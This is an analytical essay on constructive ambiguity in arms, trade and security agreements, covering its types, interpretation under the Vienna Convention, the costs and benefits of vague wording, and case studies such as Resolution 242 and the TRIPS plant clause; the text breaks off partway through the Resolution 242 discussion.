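# Constructive ambiguity in arms and technology treaties: what it buys and what it costs

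## What is constructive ambiguity?

Constructive ambiguity is wording that negotiators deliberately leave open to rival readings so that parties who disagree can adopt the same text. It appears in ceasefires, Security Council resolutions, trade agreements and arms treaties, usually on the one or two points where neither side will give way. Each government then has its own account of what the text requires. The Center for Israel Education (CIE) stresses that the parties keep their original, contradictory positions, even though they have agreed on the wording.

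Ambiguity is constructive only if both sides know they are leaving the text open. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2004), the international lawyer Michael Byers concluded that Security Council members knowingly accepted the open passages in Resolution 1441, the 2002 text on Iraq's weapons. François de Callières, a French diplomat who wrote an early eighteenth-century manual on negotiation, described ambiguity that one side doesn't understand and the other exploits. In a passage quoted in Dražen Pehar's *Diplomatic Ambiguity*, he traced disputes over treaties to the ignorance of one party and the dexterity of the other, who can later use an obscure clause as a pretext for war. The two cases can be hard to tell apart afterwards, because a government that misread a clause makes the same complaint as one that understood it and later changed its mind.

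Most writers credit the phrase to Henry Kissinger, who served Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state, but the attribution is loose. James Sebenius, co-author of *Kissinger the Negotiator* (2018) and an open admirer of Kissinger's technique, told the Nixon Foundation's podcast only that the phrase has become associated with him, much as "shuttle diplomacy" has. He named no speech or memorandum as its source. If anything, Kissinger's early writing is hostile to the idea. Pehar cites *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), which treats ambiguity as a weapon the Soviets use against the West, borrowing its language and distorting the meaning so that Western governments hesitate. Kissinger certainly practised the technique later, sometimes with borrowed wording. By Sebenius's account, Kissinger's best-known formula, on Taiwan, reworked language from the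 1950s that officials had more or less forgotten.

### Five kinds of open wording

In legal discussions, "ambiguity" often means nearly any doubt about a text, as the legal lexicographer Bryan Garner complains. The word therefore covers at least five different things, which have different effects once a dispute begins.

Ambiguity in the strict sense means two or more distinct readings. Pehar's example is "The spy put out the torch", which can mean that the spy displayed the torch or extinguished it. The reader knows exactly what the two possible meanings are, but not which one is intended. Context normally resolves this, since a sentence before or after will show whether the spy wanted light. Drafters who want to preserve both readings therefore have to keep the rest of the document from ruling either one out.

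A vague term has a single meaning, but some cases neither clearly fall under it nor clearly fall outside it. After the October 1973 war, when Israel had surrounded Egypt's Third Army on the east bank of the Suez Canal, the two countries signed a Six-Point Agreement at Kilometer 101 on the Cairo-Suez road. The agreement, set out point by point in Kenneth Stein's *The Link Between War and Diplomacy* (2001), let "non-military supplies" through to the east bank. Flour is clearly non-military and artillery shells are clearly military, but diesel fuel could be either. The agreement doesn't define the term, but it lets Israeli officers check the cargo alongside UN staff at the canal, so that people on the spot could deal with doubtful cases. A precise term would have prevented arguments over the cargo, because opposing parties can settle whether such a term applies by using the same count, measurement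 or list.

A general term covers several answers without choosing among them. The General Assembly's 1974 Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States had to address a nearly century-old dispute over compensation for foreign property that a government expropriates. The Mexican diplomat Jorge Castañeda, whom Byers quotes, thought the solution might lie in terms general and abstract enough to accommodate both positions without changing or deciding anything, and said he was tempted to call such terms deliberately ambiguous. The Charter used the phrase "appropriate compensation". "Appropriate" is also vague, and real clauses often mix the types. The United States, Britain and four other Western states still voted against the Charter.

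A treaty can be ambiguous because it leaves a question out altogether. In 1976 Israeli commandos flew into Entebbe, in Uganda, without Uganda's consent and freed the hostages from a hijacked airliner. The UN negotiations that followed led to the International Convention against the Taking of Hostages in 1979. Developed states wanted wide scope to protect their nationals and strict duties of cooperation for everyone else. Developing states feared that rescue would become an excuse for invasion. The convention, as Byers notes, neither grants nor denies a right to rescue hostages by force on another state's territory. Article 14 bars anyone from reading the treaty as a licence to violate a state's territorial integrity "in contravention of the Charter of the United Nations", but this doesn't settle the question, because the two camps disagreed about whether a raid like Entebbe contravenes the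 Charter. Francis Boyle, another lawyer whom Byers quotes, explained that the drafting committee's members deliberately avoided the legality of the raid to keep the talks from breaking down.

Treaties can also be ambiguous by mistake. Delegates settle complicated matters in a hurry, and Byers regards some unintended ambiguity as almost inevitable. Anastasiia Tarasova, in a thesis on treaties written in several languages, traces some ambiguities to terms that have no equivalent in the other language. As a rough test, drafters will fix a mistake if someone points it out before signature, but will ask to keep an ambiguity they intended. Even after signature, states can correct an error if they agree that it is one. Outsiders rarely see these exchanges, so they have to infer intent from the text and from how obvious the problem must have been.

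All five are features of a text that several states share. "Strategic ambiguity", by contrast, describes the conduct of a single state that hides what it intends to do. A 2018 commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS describes it as injecting uncertainty about outcomes into diplomacy to destabilise a country's enemies or competitors. Mikhail Troitskiy's *When is 'Enough' Enough?* defines the shared kind as a lack of clarity about the meaning of some important part of a negotiated agreement. In YaleGlobal he also discusses ambiguity by a single state, with Iran and North Korea as examples. Other states offered both countries concessions in return for less ambiguity about their nuclear programmes. He advises practitioners to be ambiguous together with their counterparts rather than alone.

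The dispute over Taiwan involves both constructive and strategic ambiguity. Washington and Beijing agreed to carefully open wording about Taiwan's status, which is constructive ambiguity. China had no say in the US policy of strategic ambiguity, under which Washington has for decades avoided a binding promise about whether it would fight for the island.

### How drafters leave a text open

Negotiators who want open wording have several ways to get it:

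| Technique | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted word | Resolution 242 (1967), in English: Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied", without "the" | All of the territories, or some |
| Differing language versions | The French text of the same resolution, which has the article | Which version governs |
| Qualifying phrase | Six-Point Agreement (1973): talks on a return to earlier lines "in the framework of" a wider agreement | A duty to return, or only to talk |
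| Undefined key term | Six-Point Agreement: "disengagement" | How far the armies move, and what else follows |
| Contradictory clauses | TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property: one sentence lets states exclude plants from patents, the next requires protection for plant varieties | How far states may leave plants unprotected |
| Weaker verb | US–China communiqué (1979): the United States "acknowledges" a Chinese position | Whether it agrees |

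The Six-Point Agreement uses two of these techniques in one sentence. Israeli forces had kept advancing after the ceasefire of 22 October, and a return to that day's lines would have ended their encirclement of the Third Army. The parties promised immediate discussions to settle "the question of the return to the October 22 positions", and a qualifying phrase placed that question within an agreement on disengagement and separation of forces. Egypt could read the sentence as a demand that Israel go back, while Israel could read it as a duty to negotiate a separation of forces, with no particular line specified.

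Nobody had defined "disengagement" either. Stein, who interviewed both of the generals who signed, reports that Israel's Aharon Yariv asked Egypt's Mohammed el-Gamasy what it meant while the photographers were still taking pictures. El-Gamasy answered that it meant moving the troops away from one another. Yariv disagreed, saying that it was "a Harvard expression" and that they could do nothing with it until Kissinger explained what he meant. Both men were recalling the exchange some nineteen years later, and Stein gives it as approximate. In little more than two weeks, the generals had still discussed depths of withdrawal, buffer zones, force levels and dates, and much of that work went into the Egyptian–Israeli disengagement agreement of January 1974.

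The Japan Times' *Beijing flubs art of ambiguity in Nobel affair* (2010) compares two verbs in the 1979 communiqué. The United States "recognizes" the People's Republic as China's sole legal government, but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. "Acknowledges" is the weaker verb because it only notes that somebody holds the position. The Chinese version uses the same verb, *chengren*, for both, so the difference disappears. The communiqué therefore belongs in both the second and last rows of the table.

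The TRIPS clause is harder to classify. Plants and plant varieties differ, so a careful lawyer can reconcile the two sentences by reading them to mean that a state may refuse patents on plants if it protects varieties by some other effective system. Byers finds the contradiction so obvious that he thinks it was intentional, and he adds that the parties promised to review the provision after four years. His inference is plausible, though it rests on the text and not on any negotiator's testimony.

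A contradiction can also span two documents. On one day in 1975, the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on Korea under the same number, 3390. Resolution A describes the armistice agreement, which had stopped the Korean War in 1953, as still indispensable to peace and security in the area. According to Resolution B, nobody can expect a durable peace while the armistice stays as it is. Byers counts the pair as a rare but deliberate form of ambiguity. It would not qualify under Pehar's definition, because an ambiguous text carries its incompatible meanings only as possibilities, whereas these two texts are each clear and contradict each other. The episode also has little in common with a negotiated compromise, except that both sides got a UN text to cite. Rival blocs sponsored the resolutions and different majorities carried them, so neither bloc had to vote for a formula it disliked.

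### What the law tells an interpreter to do

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the rules states have agreed on for interpreting treaties. Even governments that never joined it, including the United States, generally treat these rules as customary law. Lawyers also apply them, with adjustments, to resolutions and communiqués, which are not treaties.

An interpreter starts with Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires reading the terms in good faith, in their ordinary meaning, in context, and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. Under Article 31(3), the interpreter must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about what the text means, and any later practice that establishes such an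 agreement. An agreed statement, which is an interpretation that all parties adopt together, carries weight under these rules. A unilateral statement, in which one party declares how it reads the text, does not by itself bind the others.

After applying Article 31, the interpreter may turn to Article 32 and consult the drafting records and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty to confirm a reading. The interpreter can use them to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a result that is manifestly absurd or unreasonable. Under Article 33, each authentic language version of a treaty has equal authority unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one prevails, and the terms are presumed to mean the same in all of them. If a difference remains after applying Articles 31 and 32, the interpreter adopts the meaning that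 best reconciles the versions, having regard to the treaty's object and purpose. Tarasova's case studies suggest that linguistics settles only part of this in practice, and that what the states really wanted and the interests behind their choice of expression also matter.

These are sensible instructions for finding a common intention, but they help much less when the parties never had one. Suppose a lawyer applies them to the October 22 clause of the Six-Point Agreement (as a thought experiment, since the convention was not yet in force in 1973). The ordinary meaning of the words supports both readings. The other five points deal with the ceasefire, relief supplies, checkpoints and prisoners, and do not mention where the line should run. Either reading serves the purpose of a stable truce. Full drafting records would probably only confirm that the negotiators left the point open because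 they disagreed about it. The January 1974 agreement does help, but the parties had to negotiate again to reach it.

When the rules of interpretation do produce an answer, they may favour one side. Byers makes this point about TRIPS, whose overall purpose is to spread strict intellectual property protection. An appeal to the treaty's object and purpose therefore strengthens the sentence that requires protection and weakens the one that permits exclusion. States that accept a contradiction because it seems to favour neither side can later find that the rest of the treaty supports the other side's reading.

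A court would still have to give an answer. Garner describes a familiar sequence in domestic litigation: a trial court finds that a text unambiguously means one thing, an appeal court finds that it unambiguously means another, and the highest court finds with equal confidence that it means a third. The highest court's reading ends the case, whether or not it is the best one. Disputes between states often have no such final ruling. The International Court of Justice and arbitral tribunals can hear a dispute only if the states concerned consent, and governments seldom do so in disputes about their weapons or wars.

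Without a court, each government's lawyers apply the rules for themselves. Byers thinks that all the members of the Security Council probably believed their own reading of Resolution 1441 was legally correct. He attributes the split partly to small differences in interpretive method, which matter little when a text is clear but a great deal when it is open to several readings and no tribunal has jurisdiction. Two foreign ministries can therefore follow Article 31 in good faith and reach opposite results, and neither has to give way. Even a court with jurisdiction could not always settle the dispute. The Hostages Convention lets a party take a dispute over its interpretation to the International Court of Justice, unless the other side has opted out, but it contains no rule on armed rescue for the judges to apply.

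## Why do states sign words they read differently?

Opposing governments sign ambiguous clauses about wars and weapons even though each usually knows that no court will ever confirm its reading. This is less odd if treaties depend less on agreement than people suppose. In *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, Klabbers (2025) argues that the familiar picture of a treaty as a contract fits a simple sale of territory or equipment between states, but fits most other treaties badly. The title comes from the legal theorist Philip Allott, who rejected the idea that treaties record a meeting of minds. Klabbers sees much of treaty law, including the rules of interpretation, as techniques for managing disagreements that continue after signing.

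He also takes up the legal scholar Samantha Besson's distinction between disagreements over interests and disagreements over principle. Money or concessions can often settle a conflict of interests, because the two sides can compromise. Compromise is much harder on a question of principle, such as whether a state may send commandos into another country to free hostages. Negotiators left the ceasefire line of 22 October 1973 open even though it was a matter of kilometres, which they could have divided. Open wording is therefore not confined to disputes over principle, where the distinction would lead one to expect most of it.

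### What a government gains

When evenly matched sides reach a stalemate, Byers notes, an ambiguous text lets all of them claim victory, particularly when they report back to their own governments and publics. This works because each government explains the text to a different audience, and few voters hear the other side's explanation. Even an arguable text can be valuable. Byers cites a YouGov poll from March 2003 in which 76% of British respondents wanted Britain to contribute troops if the Security Council decided on military action against Iraq, but only 32% did if the United States attacked without majority support on the Council. A government facing those numbers would much rather have a resolution that its lawyers can read as an authorisation than no resolution at all. But a minister who has told parliament what a clause means will find it hard to accept another meaning later, so the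 speeches that win support for a treaty at home can also make the two readings harder to reconcile.

Open wording also lets states postpone a dispute. The American international lawyer Richard Bilder wrote in 1962 that agreement on a matter is often possible only through very broad language, which leaves the problem for later. Meanwhile each side applies its own view and keeps its position for the next round. Both sides must expect the delay to do them no great harm, though their reasons can differ. In November 1973 Egypt needed supplies for a surrounded army more urgently than it needed a ruling on the ceasefire line. Byers thinks some Security Council members wanted to postpone a war in Iraq and also to "de-legalize" the question, leaving it to politics so that the general rules on the use of force would survive.

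In a large agreement, one disputed clause can put everything else at risk. States negotiated the WTO agreements as a package, so a government that refused a sentence about plants would have had to give up the rest. Suppose the rest of a package is worth 50 to a government, and the worst reading of one clause would leave it 20 worse off. It should sign even if it is certain to lose the argument over the clause, and open wording gives it some chance of winning. The other side has the same reason to leave the clause open if it would also lose the package otherwise. The committee that drafted the Hostages Convention avoided addressing the Entebbe raid for much the same reason, and saved a treaty that obliges states to prosecute or extradite hostage-takers.

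A government that expects to lose a point outright may try to make the wording ambiguous instead. The French jurist Guy de Lacharrière, quoted by Byers, wrote that Israel had pressed hard for the ambiguity in Resolution 242, which he considered a means of limiting its defeat. This motive may also help explain a puzzle that Sampson (2016) raises in *The strategic logic of international agreement design*. By conventional wisdom, weak states should avoid ambiguous agreements with much stronger partners, who can exploit the wording later, yet weak states sign many of them. The advice has a sound basis because, as Byers points out, power has more influence over how a rule applies when the rule is ambiguous. But the weak state may be comparing the ambiguous clause, which at least leaves it something to argue, with a clear one that its partner would otherwise have dictated and that would have bound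 it from the first day.

### The plant clause in TRIPS

Ambiguous wording can also shape the next negotiation. Byers's example is Article 27(3)(b) of TRIPS, the clause with the conflicting sentences on plants. Its second sentence requires members to protect plant varieties but lets them do so "either by patents or by an effective sui generis system", or by a combination of the two. The promised review of the clause fell due in 1999.

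"Sui generis" means "of its own kind" and here refers to a system of rights designed specially for plant varieties. The best-known model comes from the treaties of UPOV, an international union for plant variety protection. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes the UPOV system as tailored to plant breeders' needs. According to IISD (2020), a Canadian-based think tank, a country can instead design a system that accommodates both large commercial firms and the informal exchange of seed and other plant material among small producers.

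Byers argues that the TRIPS text weakened the position of governments that opposed property rights in plants. Before TRIPS, they could refuse such rights as a matter of policy. Afterwards, they faced a text under which members "shall provide" protection for plant varieties. The promised review covers the existing provision and does not reopen the question of whether plants should be patentable at all. A government that still objects therefore has to argue about the meaning of a duty that it has already accepted and that the treaty's overall purpose favours. Byers concludes that the ambiguity served the states that hoped eventually for a clear requirement to grant plant patents everywhere. He allows that their opponents may have foreseen this but thought the clause was the best they could get within the package, or valued the chance of a different outcome if bargaining power shifted.

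Later events support him only in part. The review due in 1999 was still formally open when WIPO (2023), the UN's intellectual property agency, described it, although it had attracted less attention in recent years. It has not produced a duty to patent plants. The WTO's summary of the review has separate headings for the scope of the exceptions, the meaning of "effective sui generis systems" and the relationship with UPOV. Much of the argument has moved to the vague term "effective". APBREBES, a group that campaigns on plant breeding, stresses in *What is the TRIPS Agreement?* that TRIPS does not prescribe UPOV, and the treaty article under review never mentions it.

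Developing countries have nevertheless made little use of their freedom to design their own systems. Many have joined UPOV, and some have introduced patents on plant varieties. Byers expected roughly this, but the wording of TRIPS may not be the main cause. IISD points out that bilateral and regional agreements tend to require more protection than the multilateral minimum, and that an effective national system is difficult to devise. A country could have joined UPOV because a larger trading partner insisted, or because copying a ready-made law was easier than writing one. TRIPS itself required members to have some protection, with least developed countries temporarily exempt. That was a real gain for the countries that wanted stronger protection, though a smaller one than universal patents would have been.

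### Bilder's case for equivocal agreements

Bilder gave the fullest defence of ambiguous agreements in *Managing the Risks of International Agreement* (1981), in a passage that Byers quotes. He argued that merely having a written agreement can encourage cooperative attitudes, create institutions, and set the limits within which the parties later reach a more genuine agreement. A review clause sets a date for officials to meet again, and a standing commission gives them counterparts on the other side who know the issues.

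He thought the case for ambiguity was strongest when the only alternative was to postpone seeking an agreement. As circumstances change, governments may see more clearly how far their interests diverge, and their positions may harden until they cannot agree even on an ambiguous text. On this view, waiting for a better text is often a mistake.

Bilder's case depends on how the parties' positions are likely to change. Delay sometimes helps, for instance when a new government or a new method of measurement makes a precise term acceptable. But a framework that makes a later agreement easier can also make one particular agreement more likely. Byers uses the same passage to explain why the plant clause helped one side in this way.

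### Gaps left to save effort

Economists can explain unclear agreements without assuming deep disagreement. In incomplete-contract theory, parties leave gaps because it costs too much to foresee every case and write a rule for it. Suppose a rule for an unlikely event would cost 1 to negotiate, the event has a 2% chance of happening, and having no rule would then cost 20. The expected loss from the gap is 0.4, which is less than the cost of negotiating the rule, so it makes sense to leave the rule out. *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts* (Horn, Maggi and Staiger, 2010) builds a model of trade agreements on this idea, in which the best available agreement may be incomplete because contracting is costly.

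Giovanni Maggi noted in a 2011 NBER research summary that most WTO disputes are about how to interpret vague provisions, or about matters the agreement does not cover, and not simply about enforcing clear duties. One important role for the WTO's court may therefore be to complete the agreement.

This theory fits the case of the diesel fuel on the road to Suez better than the case of Entebbe. A full list of permitted cargo would have taken time to negotiate, and Egypt's Third Army had little time. The drafters of the Hostages Convention, by contrast, could easily foresee an armed rescue, because one had just taken place. They could have written the rule in a sentence if they had agreed on it. Theorists can count the disagreement itself as a contracting cost, but then the theory explains little about why some clauses cause disagreement and others don't.

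The reason for a gap also affects whether the parties will want a tribunal to rule on it. Both should welcome a sensible ruling that fills a gap they left to save effort. But if they left it because they disagreed, a ruling would settle the disagreement in favor of one party, so the other has good reason to keep the tribunal out.

*Agree to Disagree?* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020) models both practical and political reasons for vagueness in environmental treaties. In the model, governments bargain over how precise the text should be, and each knows more than the others about its own institutional capacity. Vague wording lets each government fit its policy to that capacity. It also makes noncompliance less risky, because it is hard to tell whether a policy breaks a vague promise. That suits whoever leads the negotiations, since a treaty that many states visibly violate looks insignificant. The model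 predicts fairly precise texts with wide membership among developed states. In talks among developing states, or where capacities are spread evenly, negotiators may have to choose between precision and membership.

For states that mainly fear unforeseen events, a precise treaty with a fixed term, such as five years, can sometimes serve as well as a vague permanent one. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* examined a random sample of agreements and found that states used fixed durations more often when uncertainty was higher and when they were more averse to risk, and less often when such provisions were burdensome.

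### Agreeing on the action or on the words

Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreements" work almost in the reverse way to constructive ambiguity, though the two sound similar. In such an agreement, people settle on a particular outcome and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle (Sunstein 1995, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*). When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more specific. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas 2021) proposes using the idea in AI policy where a theoretical dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. It lists the Universal Declaration of Human Rights among the idea's achievements.

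The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows how this can work in a treaty. The text that Kassab and Zaki quote limits each party's yearly consumption of the listed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to 25% of its 1986 level from 1994, and to zero from 1996. One government might accept these limits out of concern for public health, and another because its chemical companies sell substitutes. They can disagree about the reasons for the limits and still measure consumption the same way.

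With constructive ambiguity, the parties agree on the wording but disagree about what they will do. Two WTO members can both endorse "an effective sui generis system" while one plans a light registration scheme and the other expects something close to a patent. In the compensation dispute, Castañeda looked for terms general enough to cover both positions, whereas Sunstein's participants would have looked for a particular payment that both sides could accept. One can distinguish the two approaches by asking each government what it will do the day after signature. If the answers match, the parties have an agreement in Sunstein's sense, even if their reasons differ.

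An incompletely theorized agreement is usually sturdier than an ambiguous clause, because the parties can carry it out for decades without having to discuss their reasons. An ambiguous clause becomes harder to sustain as soon as somebody has to act on the disputed point. But negotiators can't always use Sunstein's approach. Klabbers notes that Sunstein was writing about judges, not lawmakers. A judge has to decide the case, so the participants keep looking for a result they can share. Diplomats who can't agree on any specific action may end up with no text, or sign one that leaves the action open.

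### When is vague wording worth the risk?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement would be worth 10 a year for ten years. The parties can have a vague text now, but each year it carries a 10% chance of a dispute that ends the deal and causes a loss of 40. Or they can hold out for a precise text, with a 30% chance of agreeing on one after two years, which then holds for the remaining eight.

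The precise text is easy to value. Eight years at 10 a year make 80, and a 30% chance of 80 is worth 24.

Under the vague text, each year that the agreement reaches brings a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 40, so it is worth 9 − 4 = 5 on average. The agreement is certain to reach the first year, has a 90% chance of reaching the second, an 81% chance of reaching the third, and so on. These chances add up to about 6.5 over ten years, so the vague text is worth about 6.5 × 5, or roughly 33, in total. It is therefore the better choice, although it has only a 35% chance of lasting the full ten years.

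If *p* is the yearly chance of a dispute, the general formula for the vague text is (10 − 50*p*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰] / *p*. Its value falls quickly as disputes become more likely:

| Yearly chance of a dispute | Value of the vague text | Chance of agreement at which the precise text is equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 75% |
| 10% | 33 | 41% |
| 12% | 24 | 30% |
| 20% | 0 | 0% |

If the yearly chance of a dispute is 10%, holding out for precise wording is the better choice once that wording has more than about a 41% chance of being agreed. At 20%, the vague text is worth nothing on average, so holding out is better even if precise wording has only a slim chance. Negotiators can rarely tell in advance whether the chance of a dispute is 10% or 20%, but on these numbers that difference determines whether they should sign.

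The comparison assumes that parties who hold out and fail end up with nothing. If they could still fall back on the vague text for the last eight years, holding out would be worth about 44, more than signing at once. Bilder warned that this fallback might disappear, and with these numbers holding out is better only if the vague text has at least a 43% chance of still being available. The parties could also sign the vague text now and keep negotiating. If the deal survives two years and they then still have a 30% chance of replacing it with a precise text, this option is worth about 45. It is worth less if having a text reduces the pressure to negotiate, as the long review of the plant clause suggests it can.

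The model treats the parties as one, although a dispute may hurt one state and benefit another. It gives no extra weight to early years and assumes that having no agreement does no harm, which would be absurd for a ceasefire. Governments sometimes resolve a dispute without ending the deal, and they sometimes break precise treaties, but the model allows for neither. It also assumes that a vague text delivers the full 10 a year until a dispute arises, and there is evidence against that.

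### Does open wording only hide a failure?

Critics object that a text with two readings hides the lack of an agreement. The signatories hold a ceremony and then behave as they would have anyway, while the public believes the parties have settled something.

*The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram 2016) provides some of the best evidence for the worry that states neglect flexibly worded duties. The effect of wording is hard to isolate because states tend to use flexible language for the most controversial provisions, so the controversy could also explain the neglect. Linos and Pegram therefore chose the 1991 Paris Principles, a non-binding set of standards for national human rights institutions, because states had almost no opportunity to dilute the language. They tracked 22 safeguards in 107 countries. Democracies and authoritarian states both followed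 the firm terms closely, but authoritarian states ignored the flexibly worded tasks or put less effort into them. Linos and Pegram conclude that if flexible wording has no more effect than leaving a task out, compromise has much greater drawbacks than people had believed. In a plain-language summary, they add that weak wording on controversial items may even do harm, because states may concentrate on the firmly worded duties at the expense of the others.

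Kassab and Zaki's study of five climate and ozone agreements between 1980 and 2018 is even less favourable to vague wording. Countries were less likely to ratify the vaguer agreements, and ratifying vague agreements was associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions. This seems to weaken the claim that vague wording attracts members, though the five agreements differ in many other ways, and the precision index includes sanctions and incentives for developing countries, which measure a treaty's strength as well as its clarity. The evidence from the Paris Principles is more persuasive, but it concerns tasks that governments could quietly neglect. A clause with two rival readings is different, because each side watches for breaches of its own reading.

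Defenders reply that the critics are comparing the ambiguous text with a clear one that nobody would have signed. Byers says that the Security Council's choice in November 2002 was between an ambiguous resolution and no resolution, and that it will often face the same choice. *Still agreeing to disagree* (Byers 2021) extends the argument to resolutions on Libya and Syria and rejects the view that deliberate ambiguity is a "design weakness". Neither of the statistical studies can test this reply, because both leave out negotiations that collapsed for lack of acceptable wording.

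Negotiators can always defend ambiguous wording by saying that the alternative was no agreement, whether or not that is true. The claim is more believable when they have tried precise drafts and failed, or when a deadline is close and delay would do harm. The defence is also stronger when little of the agreement depends on the ambiguous clause. The Hostages Convention could leave the legality of armed rescue unsettled because its duties to prosecute or extradite hostage-takers did not depend on the answer. If the disputed clause is the main reason for having a treaty, and governments treat flexible wording as Linos and Pegram found authoritarian states do, signing may achieve little more than walking away.

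## What did the wording of Resolutions 242 and 1441 achieve?

The open question was a side issue in the Hostages Convention, but in Resolutions 242 and 1441 it was the main reason for having a text. Resolution 242, of November 1967, left open how much Israel had to give up of the land it had captured that June. Resolution 1441, of November 2002, left open whether any state could invade Iraq without a further vote. The Security Council adopted both unanimously. Neither is a treaty, and the states that had to carry them out had no vote. Israel and its Arab neighbours could only speak in the 1967 debate, and Iraq was not on the Council in 2002.

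### How the withdrawal clause lost its article

In the Six Day War of June 1967, Israel took the Sinai Peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 242 (1967)* names two principles for a lasting peace. The first is "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict", and the second is an end to belligerency and the right of every state to live "within secure and recognized boundaries". The preamble emphasises "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". The French text of the first principle is "Retrait des forces armées israéliennes des territoires occupés lors du récent conflit". Since "des" before "territoires" contracts "de" and "les", a French reader would normally read this as withdrawal from *the* occupied territories.

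The Arab states could have had a clearer text four months earlier. Michael Lynk recounts in *Conceived in Law* (2007) that the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed in July on a draft that would have sent Israel back to its lines of 4 June. Arab diplomats rejected it because it acknowledged Israel's right to exist in peace without addressing the rights of the Palestinian refugees. Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, who had found the draft terrifying, was relieved. By the autumn the Americans had a new draft, vetted by Eban, with neither "the" nor "all" before "territories". The British ambassador, Lord Caradon, used its withdrawal wording in his compromise and took the principle in the preamble from other drafts. The Arab states therefore got weaker wording in November than they had refused in July, the kind of loss Bilder warned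 of when he argued against waiting.

Supporters of a partial withdrawal often add that the Soviet Union tried to insert "all" and failed. The attempt apparently took place in private. The lawyer John McHugo, in *Resolution 242* (2002), relays a claim from Israeli sources that the Soviet premier asked President Johnson to accept the word and that Johnson refused. The Soviet draft resolution, which the UN Security Council's *1381st Meeting* (1967) records in full, called on the parties to withdraw "to the positions they held before 5 June 1967", without using "all" in that clause. The Council never voted on the draft because the Soviet delegate chose not to press it. According to Israel's UN ambassador, Caradon himself tried to insert "the" and gave way under American and Israeli pressure.

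Once Caradon had tabled his draft, he refused to change it. He told the Council that both sides were pressing him over the withdrawal clause, and that the whole draft would collapse if people started removing parts of it. He also warned against "over-definition in advance". The Council's immediate purpose was to send a special representative to the region, and he feared that its members might never agree on detailed instructions for the representative.

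### What delegates said at the vote

The UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (22 November 1967) shows how openly the members disagreed. Shortly before the vote, India's delegate said that the draft committed the Council to total withdrawal from all the territories, which he listed, from Sinai to the Old City of Jerusalem. He said that India would vote on that understanding. Caradon replied that delegations no doubt had their own interpretations, but that only the resolution would bind them. On that view, India's speech was a unilateral statement, as were all the others. Goldberg later made the same point, saying that he had voted for the draft resolution and his own speech, but not for every other speech about it.

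The Soviet Union announced that it had voted for the draft as India interpreted it. Eban, who had no vote, told India's delegate not to read into the text adjectives and place names that the negotiators had deliberately left out. At the end of the meeting, Eban added that he was sending his government only the original English text.

Caradon called the wording clear, Canada's delegate said that it spoke for itself, and France's found no ambiguity about withdrawal in the French version. Argentina's delegate was more candid and said that he would have preferred "all the territories". Syria's delegate, speaking before the vote, called the demand for withdrawal vague and quoted a news report that Israel "could live" with it, partly because it did not specify the pre-war lines. Everyone in the room must have known about the problem. Byers notes that the Israeli jurist Shabtai Rosenne thought any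 ambiguity was unintentional, which is possible for the article in the French text but very hard to believe of the omission in the English.

Lynk counts eight of the fifteen members as saying explicitly that Israel had to return everything, and Britain and France as saying so in more muted language. McHugo also reaches a total of ten. Both counts are generous. Only five members (Bulgaria, India, Mali, Nigeria and the Soviet Union) explicitly said that the resolution meant all the territories, and France reached the same result through its own language. Argentina regretted that the clause lacked "all", so its statement is weak evidence that the clause meant "all". But no voting member said that Israel could keep any of the land. The United States, Canada, Denmark, Japan and China, whose seat Taiwan then held, did not say how much of it Israel had to leave.

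### The case for partial withdrawal

Supporters of this reading start from the drafting history. The Council considered drafts that plainly required a full withdrawal, but adopted one that did not. They argue that an interpreter should not restore a word that negotiators debated and left out. In 1969 the British foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, told the House of Commons that the omission of "all" was deliberate, and that the clauses on withdrawal and boundaries should be read together.

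The second argument is that if the parties have yet to draw secure and recognised boundaries, a duty to return to the pre-war lines would leave them very little to negotiate. Before the war, Israel and its neighbours had only the armistice lines of 1949, which the armistice agreements had never treated as political boundaries. Goldberg told the Council a week before the vote that secure and recognised boundaries still had to be agreed. Eban held that Israeli forces would move from the ceasefire lines only as part of a peace that established new boundaries. Goldberg wrote in 1973 that the resolution "tilts" towards adjustments for Israel's security, without endorsing a complete redrawing of the map.

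The obvious objection is the preamble's ban on acquiring territory by war, which supporters answer in two ways. Ruth Lapidoth, in *Security Council Resolution 242 at Twenty Five* (1992), writes that preambles to Council resolutions carry much less weight than the operative part. Michael Wood, a British Foreign Office lawyer, has warned that drafters use them as a dumping ground for proposals that members will not accept elsewhere. Other lawyers, including Stephen Schwebel and Julius Stone, have argued that the ban does not cover land that a state captures in self-defence.

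### The case for full withdrawal

McHugo denies that a missing "all" implies "some". He imagines a park notice that reads "Dogs must be kept on the lead near ponds". No owner would think the rule covers only some dogs or only some ponds. Resolution 242 itself calls for free navigation "through international waterways in the area", again without "all", and nobody suggests that the Council meant to exclude some of them.

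This is a good answer to the claim that the English clause can only mean a partial withdrawal, but it doesn't prove that the clause can only mean a full one. Plural nouns without an article tend to cover the whole class in general rules, such as rules about dogs or navigation, but often don't when they describe a particular event. For example, "The bank withdrew from countries it had entered in the 1990s" could be true if the bank left three of them and stayed in five.

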